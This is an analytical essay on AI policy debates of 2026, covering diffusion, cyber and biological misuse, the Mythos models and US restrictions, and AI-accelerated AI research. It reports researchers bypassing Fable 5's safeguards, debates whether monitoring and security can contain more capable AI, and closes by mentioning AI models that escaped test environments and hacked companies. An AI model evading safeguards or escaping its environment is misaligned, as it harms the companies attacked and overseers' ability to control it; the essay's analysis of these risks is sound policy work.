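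Someone who favours restrictions could argue that they are the better choice, because a plan that depends on many competent agencies may never be carried out. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments will need the same competence for every later technology, so avoiding the problem now only postpones it.

Their answer is better as a long-term plan than as advice for 2027, when Congress will be no easier to work with. But restrictions need competent officials too. An understaffed testing centre can't evaluate models properly, whether its job is to advise developers or to block them. Weak government is therefore a reason to expect less from both restrictions and resilience, though it hurts resilience more because many more people have to act.

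Jackson offers a partial way around the problem. Firms, infrastructure operators, cities and states can build resilience without waiting for Congress, much as they prepared for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This would most help organisations with money and expertise. A small school district has little of either, and Kapoor and Narayanan list schools among the institutions that are under-defended.

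### Who profits from diffusion?

Diffusion policy can also become a subsidy for AI companies. The *Foreign Affairs* essay advises Washington to accept offers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were, "at least for now", letting the government use their models "virtually for free". Once an agency has trained its staff on one company's product and built its procedures around it, the company can raise the price, and switching will be expensive.

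Some proposals are openly meant to help American companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* calls for "full-stack diffusion", which means promoting American AI products around the world through financing, export controls and technical standards. This policy has a national security argument behind it, but it differs from Ding's, because a country can sell a lot of AI abroad while its own hospitals and schools use it badly.

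The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI makes the industry's current direction seem inevitable. Talk of diffusion could easily have the same effect if officials measured success by how much people use AI. Prabhakar and Ramzanali are wary of this. They object to government deferring to industry and want public money to go to uses that companies have little reason to develop.

The risk is smallest when governments pay for complements that work with any company's model, such as open data, general training and independent testing. These would keep their value if an agency changed supplier, and the test results might lead the agency not to buy at all. A long contract for one company's chatbot would be much harder to justify on Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, even if it led more public employees to use AI.

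## Does slow diffusion also delay cyberattacks and biological misuse?

Slow diffusion does not delay misuse. A hospital has to test a new AI tool, train its staff and rewrite its procedures before the tool does much good, but a criminal can misuse the same model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, so their case against drastic measures to prevent misuse rests on a separate claim, that defenders can keep up with attackers. The record of 2026 supports that claim fairly well for large technology companies but much less for hospitals, schools and small government agencies. It also suggests that holding back a dangerous model for a few months is worthwhile if defenders can use it in the meantime.

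### Derek Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he had seen about AI, but asked "what if it's wrong?" He agreed that growth and employment looked normal so far. He also agreed that arms races between attack and defence are normal, since locks and lockpicks have improved together for centuries without destroying the world.

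According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because a model can turn out to have abilities its developers did not expect, which makes earlier technologies a poor guide to what might go wrong. He therefore thinks extraordinary rules could be justified.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied that the danger of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. An AI that finds flaws in software could help a thief break into a bank's computers, or help the bank fix the flaws first.

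Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of automated security tools. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program large numbers of odd inputs until it fails. They have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because the security industry paid for much of their development. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already been through one jump to superhuman ability in finding flaws, and that it did so without restricting the tools.

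When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government help might have reduced the damage, and expect AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will diffuse slowly, which makes the worry about misuse more serious, because institutions that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to defend themselves with it. If hospitals take decades to adopt new technology, they could spend much of that time exposed to criminals who adopted AI immediately.

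### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic provided a good test of these arguments on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it.

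Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead. People who thought the two models were equally good were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or using tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

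The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws rose to 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

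The comparison with fuzzers is weakest for turning flaws into attacks, which is what Mythos Preview does best. A fuzzer can show that a program breaks, but a skilled person usually has to turn that into an attack. Mythos Preview could often do this too, so an attacker would need less skill. Defenders also benefit, because a model that can demonstrate a flaw wastes less of their time on false alarms.

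Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reported a step up in a field where AI was already improving fast. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. But Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

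*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, argues for treating Mythos Preview as a national security risk that needs urgent action. One can agree with this and still doubt that the model could break into a major bank, because many other targets are not well defended, including important systems and schools with only one IT technician.

### Washington changes its mind

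The Trump administration was at first dismissive of AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's requirement that developers share safety test results, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By May 2026 the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos Preview. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the government's actions fit his explanation. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, mainly for security reasons. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models early.

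The dispute over those 70 companies shows how hard it is to restrict a tool that helps both attackers and defenders. Giving more companies access could have helped repair more software, but it would also have raised the risk of the model leaking.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, less than two weeks after he had called off a signing ceremony with hours to go, according to The Washington Times (2026). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a system that works as follows:

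1. Agencies build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access, so that those partners can strengthen critical infrastructure.

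The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. The abandoned draft had allowed 90 days of government access instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Much of the rest of the order is the kind of policy Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. It told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first.

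### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. The two were the same model underneath, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

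The government never published the order, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but they had never used one so broadly.

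The letter that ended the restriction supports this explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or to share them with foreigners inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed" export (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The government had therefore used export controls to require a licence ten days after promising that its new executive order would not create such a requirement.

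A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't check whether it knew of something worse.

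Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard.

As a defensive measure, the order was badly designed. It took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to fix software. Many security teams include foreign nationals. One industry figure warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that a "blunt restriction can hurt defenders, slow patching". Before the suspension, the European Union had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026).

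The restriction lasted 18 days. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious ways around its safeguards quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

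The voluntary testing system took shape in August, but the White House still had not published its rules in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the rules to large companies but largely left out open-source developers, whose models the government cannot recall once they are released.

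### How much time does a restriction buy?

Open-weight models limit what any restriction on companies such as Anthropic can achieve, because attackers no longer need a restricted model once an open-weight one matches it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that the public was "at most a few months, not years" behind the frontier. Later measurements support this, though the gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

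| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI used different tests, so its later, slightly larger figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

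If open-weight models follow Mythos Preview by the average gap of four to seven months, one of similar skill would appear between early August and early November 2026. But defenders may have longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. The earlier trend would not have reached its level until November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they would get there between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after Mythos Preview was announced.

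According to Epoch AI's October figure, the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was about as capable as the leading closed models were in the spring. That figure is too rough to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Even four months is useful to a large software company. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm in Glasswing, said that advanced models took under three weeks to do a year's worth of testing for weaknesses. When a large software company repairs a widely used product, the update benefits every hospital that installs it, even if nobody there has heard of Mythos.

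Attackers can use a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs, so defenders may have days instead of months to install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 per release.

Governments have been slow to use the time. The clearinghouse that Trump ordered, now called Gold Eagle, opened in mid-July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A month later, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they had doubts about its funding and about whether a small, voluntary programme could handle the large number of newly discovered flaws. If the head start was four months, the shortest estimate, most of it had passed before the government's main coordinating body opened.

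Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept criminals from getting the model on the same day as the companies whose software they wanted to attack, though some people conclude that restriction is pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is right that the restriction can't last. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, which had just called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

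On this evidence, governments need both restriction and resilience. A staged release such as Glasswing gives defenders a head start, which is valuable even if short. But it does little for a rural hospital unless somebody also pays for its updates and replaces equipment that can no longer receive them. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly call Glasswing important but insufficient. The June order achieved far less than Glasswing because it restricted defenders too.

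### The flaws in internet cryptography

The year's most serious warning concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. On 5 December, researchers at Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics and are not affected.

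This is good evidence for Thompson's point that AI can have abilities nobody planned for, because both companies learned what their models could do only by testing them. It also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that defenders can benefit from going first, since the companies found the flaws before releasing the models and told the government promptly.

The companies responded with both restriction and resilience. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they limited access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They also moved up their own systems' switch to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that cryptography was not about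 to collapse.

Their timetable gives a sense of how much defenders can do in a few months. The period from the announcement to the end of June 2027 is just under seven months, the top of the range for the open-weight gap in cybersecurity. Two of the world's most capable technology companies may need all of that time to change their own systems, although they will finish the critical ones sooner. A local council with old software and no cryptographers will probably take much longer. Defenders have a little more time than this comparison implies, because the gap is between released models and these discoveries came from unreleased ones.

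The companies' secrecy also has a drawback. Because they did not name the affected algorithms, most organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first. The government's messages were confusing too. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A hospital manager who read both could reasonably have been unsure whether to spend money on replacing systems in 2027.

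### Biological weapons

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about biology. AI may make dangerous information easier to find, but an attacker would still need materials, access to specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills. Governments can make those steps harder without controlling AI. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and officials could track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to get past these defences, so that governments find the gaps before an attacker does.

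Such measures work whichever model the attacker uses, unlike safeguards inside a model, which a developer can't enforce after people have downloaded it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

But screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, since an attacker will look for one that doesn't. It also works best against dangers already identified, which is a weakness if Thompson is right that AI will create unfamiliar ones. And better AI could reduce one of the obstacles on Kapoor and Narayanan's list. A model can't provide a laboratory, but it might teach some of the practical skill that people now learn from colleagues.

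The offence-defence balance is also less favourable in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine takes longer to develop, test and distribute, and some diseases have none. Defenders can't count on fixing the problem after the first attack, so the success of Glasswing's partners in repairing software is weak evidence of how well a society would cope with a new disease.

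This strengthens the case for testing a model's biological abilities before releasing its weights. Legitimate users would lose something by waiting a few months, but a developer that finds a serious danger in that time can still decide not to publish the weights. After publication, the only remaining safeguards would be screening and control of materials.

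## Could AI that improves AI bypass the bottlenecks?

AI can bypass many of the bottlenecks while it stays inside the company that builds it. A developer can use its own models for research without approval from a hospital or a regulator. By autumn 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR thought AI was probably the main reason. Nobody knows whether the speed-up will keep growing, because AI agents are still poor at open-ended research and experiments need scarce computing power. The resulting AI would still be slowed by institutions, unless it were capable enough to change or evade them.

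### The argument from internal use

The best-known version of this argument is in AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the team behind *AI 2027*. Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. His team's forecast depends most on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are the quickest to adopt AI because they face little regulation, their staff are skilled at using it, and they can use a new model as soon as it works.

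The argument goes as follows:

1. A developer uses its best model to write code and run experiments.
2. The research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner.
3. The next model is better at research and speeds it up again.
4. When the developer finally applies its AI to the outside world, the AI is far more capable than anything the public has seen.

When Cotra and Narayanan debated the question in 2025, Cotra said she was most worried about a world in which AI's effects are "back-loaded" because companies use it almost entirely to build better AI. The change could then take a few years inside the companies but seem sudden to everyone else. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement and predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

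*AI 2027* presented the argument as a story about a fictional American company whose AI agents each help to build the next. In his reply, Alexander gave a window of 2 to 10 years for a self-improvement loop to start, which is much wider than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's role in AI development would probably grow gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. Alexander agreed, but said the argument doesn't need a sudden jump, pointing out that a smooth curve can still rise very steeply.

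The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is true, so a government can't infer from light use of AI in offices that the models inside AI companies are weak. But officials also need to know when AI will affect hospitals and jobs, and that depends heavily on institutions.

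### How long a task can AI finish?

METR tries to measure how much work AI can do alone. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

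The pace has since increased. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and harder tasks and found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

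The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026), and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the task times were consistently off by as much as people differ in speed, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon of 27 hours would become 12 or 62.

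Equal steps on METR's chart can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this easy stretch can't explain the progress since then.

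### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Time horizons measure what a model can do on a test. METR also tried to find out whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

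METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

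Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgment of a few people who saw the data. On the other hand, the result seems to have surprised METR's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

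Anthropic's own figures also suggest that AI is doing more of the work of improving AI. Besides writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The models may overrate Claude's contribution, but the same bias would have affected the February figure, so the increase is more convincing than the 26% figure itself.

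METR and Anthropic disagreed somewhat about how far this had gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for automated research. Recursive self-improvement is easier to observe than AGI, but an evaluator and a developer with much of the same evidence can still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

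### What does a doubling imply?

If overall progress doubled, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of that help. Cotra has since joined METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Progress comes from computing power and from better methods.** Methods must therefore speed up by more than the total. For example, suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. To go from two units to four with no change in the growth of computing power, methods would have to contribute three units instead of one. Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times.
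2. **Better methods come from labour and from experiments.** If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). With the computing power fixed, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes 4 times as much.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the help they need at about 10 times.

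Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's answer. Both numbers are uncertain, because people are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, and the squaring in the second step depends on labour and experiments being equally important.

The calculation also shows how strong the bottlenecks inside an AI company are. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the extra code probably had little value. But even on Cotra's figures, a tenfold increase in labour only doubled the pace of progress, because the researchers still had to wait for experiments.

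Cotra nevertheless considers METR's result the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would be sooner than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team. Mowshowitz puts the current speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

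### The year's proofs

The most striking evidence of what AI can now discover comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Earlier that year, AI had produced a computer-checked proof that solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) calls the Riemann proof possibly the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

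Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, also notes that some forecasters with proven records badly underestimated AI in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

The proofs show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know, but they are weaker evidence that it can run AI research. A computer can check every step of a proof, so the AI can reliably tell whether it has succeeded. But someone with a new idea for training models may have to train a large one to find out whether the idea works, and must first decide whether the test is worth the cost.

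### A research trial with a human verdict

Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues, who tested this kind of judgment directly, run CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, realistic tasks and studies in detail what they do (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they asked agents to answer the central questions of two research papers that were not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers online. The original researchers then graded the results.

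One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, Kirgis and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The agent ran in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to other agents.

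The graders rejected both resulting papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence and writing that was very hard to follow. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, the company's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The agents were good at the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed a large literature without help. In a survey before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also proposed hypotheses much like the ones the original researchers started with.

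The agents failed mainly because they gave up on those hypotheses too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, dropped them and wrote up weak negative results. They spent less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

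The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised. If AI can recognise bad research, developers might use its verdicts to train models to do better research, much as they use automatic tests to train models to program. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this trial whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a public position that the result supports. The team reduced this problem by including collaborators with other views and releasing most of the agents' records. Scores this low leave little doubt about these two papers.

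The bigger problem is that the trial's models are out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones, and at the pace of progress METR has measured, models improve a lot in a few months. In November, Kapoor and colleagues were still planning to repeat the trial with newer models.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Such a gap is to be expected because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its score. This works well when a computer can score each attempt, but much less well when experts disagree about what a good answer is, or when nobody will know for months whether an answer was good.

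METR's November update supports part of the claim. It included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

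Epoch AI found the same pattern earlier. The measures on which AI progress had sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. So a gap exists, but there is little evidence that it is growing, because researchers have rarely measured open-ended work at more than one date.

The gap may also be large on ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examined the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario's estimates were more than 110 times as long at both companies.

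Naam had to convert scores on one index into METR's hours, so his ratios are rough, but only an enormous error could account for a gap that large. His result is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's claim that events are ahead of *AI 2027*. They could both be right if AI speeds up research without doing long projects alone. For example, a researcher can split a month's project into 50 short tasks, give each one to an agent and check the results.

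This also reconciles the CRUX trial with METR's findings at Anthropic. People there choose what to work on and judge whether it succeeded, while AI does a growing share of the work in between. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined targets. If most of it is steady improvement, agents that would fail at NeurIPS could still automate most of an AI company's research.

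### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

AI could help people do research twice as fast without causing an intelligence explosion, which requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

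His main doubt concerns computing power. Researchers need chips to test new methods, and more ideas from AI don't make those chips arrive faster. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the view that computing power would prevent any large speed-up, but doesn't rule out that it will become the limit later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, which would make them expensive to discover.

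Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers can't tell how METR reached this conclusion or what might change it.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that more research would mean faster progress. The number of machine learning papers was doubling in under two years, but most researchers kept working on variations of the transformer. They pointed to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. AI that produced thousands of papers could make this worse. METR's result is evidence against such conformity being a near-term limit, because progress did speed up, but it could still matter once current methods stop producing gains.

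They also argued that AI must learn many jobs from real-world experience, which a company can't collect faster by improving its models. Alexander replies that AI could become able to learn from less experience. Driverless cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would not need two decades, and he sees no reason to think human efficiency is the limit.

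The comparison slightly overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. But it still shows that some of what Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a speed limit comes from today's methods. Research inside AI companies might improve those methods, but it can't shorten an experiment that depends on a slow process outside the computer, such as the development of a disease.

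### Could a stronger AI remove the other bottlenecks?

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that better AI, however quickly it comes, must still go through hospitals, courts and firms. Alexander counters that a superintelligent AI could help its owners remove these obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. He adds that governments are themselves enthusiastic users of AI, citing a survey in which 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week.

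How far AI that improves AI could bypass a bottleneck depends on what causes it. Some bottlenecks come from waiting for permission, as when a regulator takes two years to read an application. A persuasive AI, or one that makes its case with much better evidence, could shorten such delays a lot. Others exist because the process itself takes time. If doctors want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, persuading the regulator won't produce the answer sooner. The regulator could approve the drug without the answer, but then patients would bear the risk.

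Alexander worries more that AI might act without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on auditing, monitoring and ordinary computer security to keep AI under control. Alexander agrees that these can work while AI is roughly as capable as people, but he expects them to fail once AI is more capable than that. He explains why with a joke by computer scientist James Mickens about Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but nothing on their computer will protect them from Mossad if it is determined to get their data. Spy agencies therefore put great effort into ensuring their agents are loyal, and Alexander wants AI developers to put the same effort into shaping AI's goals.

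An AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to bypass slow adoption. The AI models that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 were far from it, and nobody had decided to deploy them against the companies they hacked. These incidents show that Narayanan and Kapoor can't rely on slow deployment to prevent harm from an AI that acts without permission. They need their separate claim that people can keep AI under control. The incidents don't show that an AI could take lasting control of anything.

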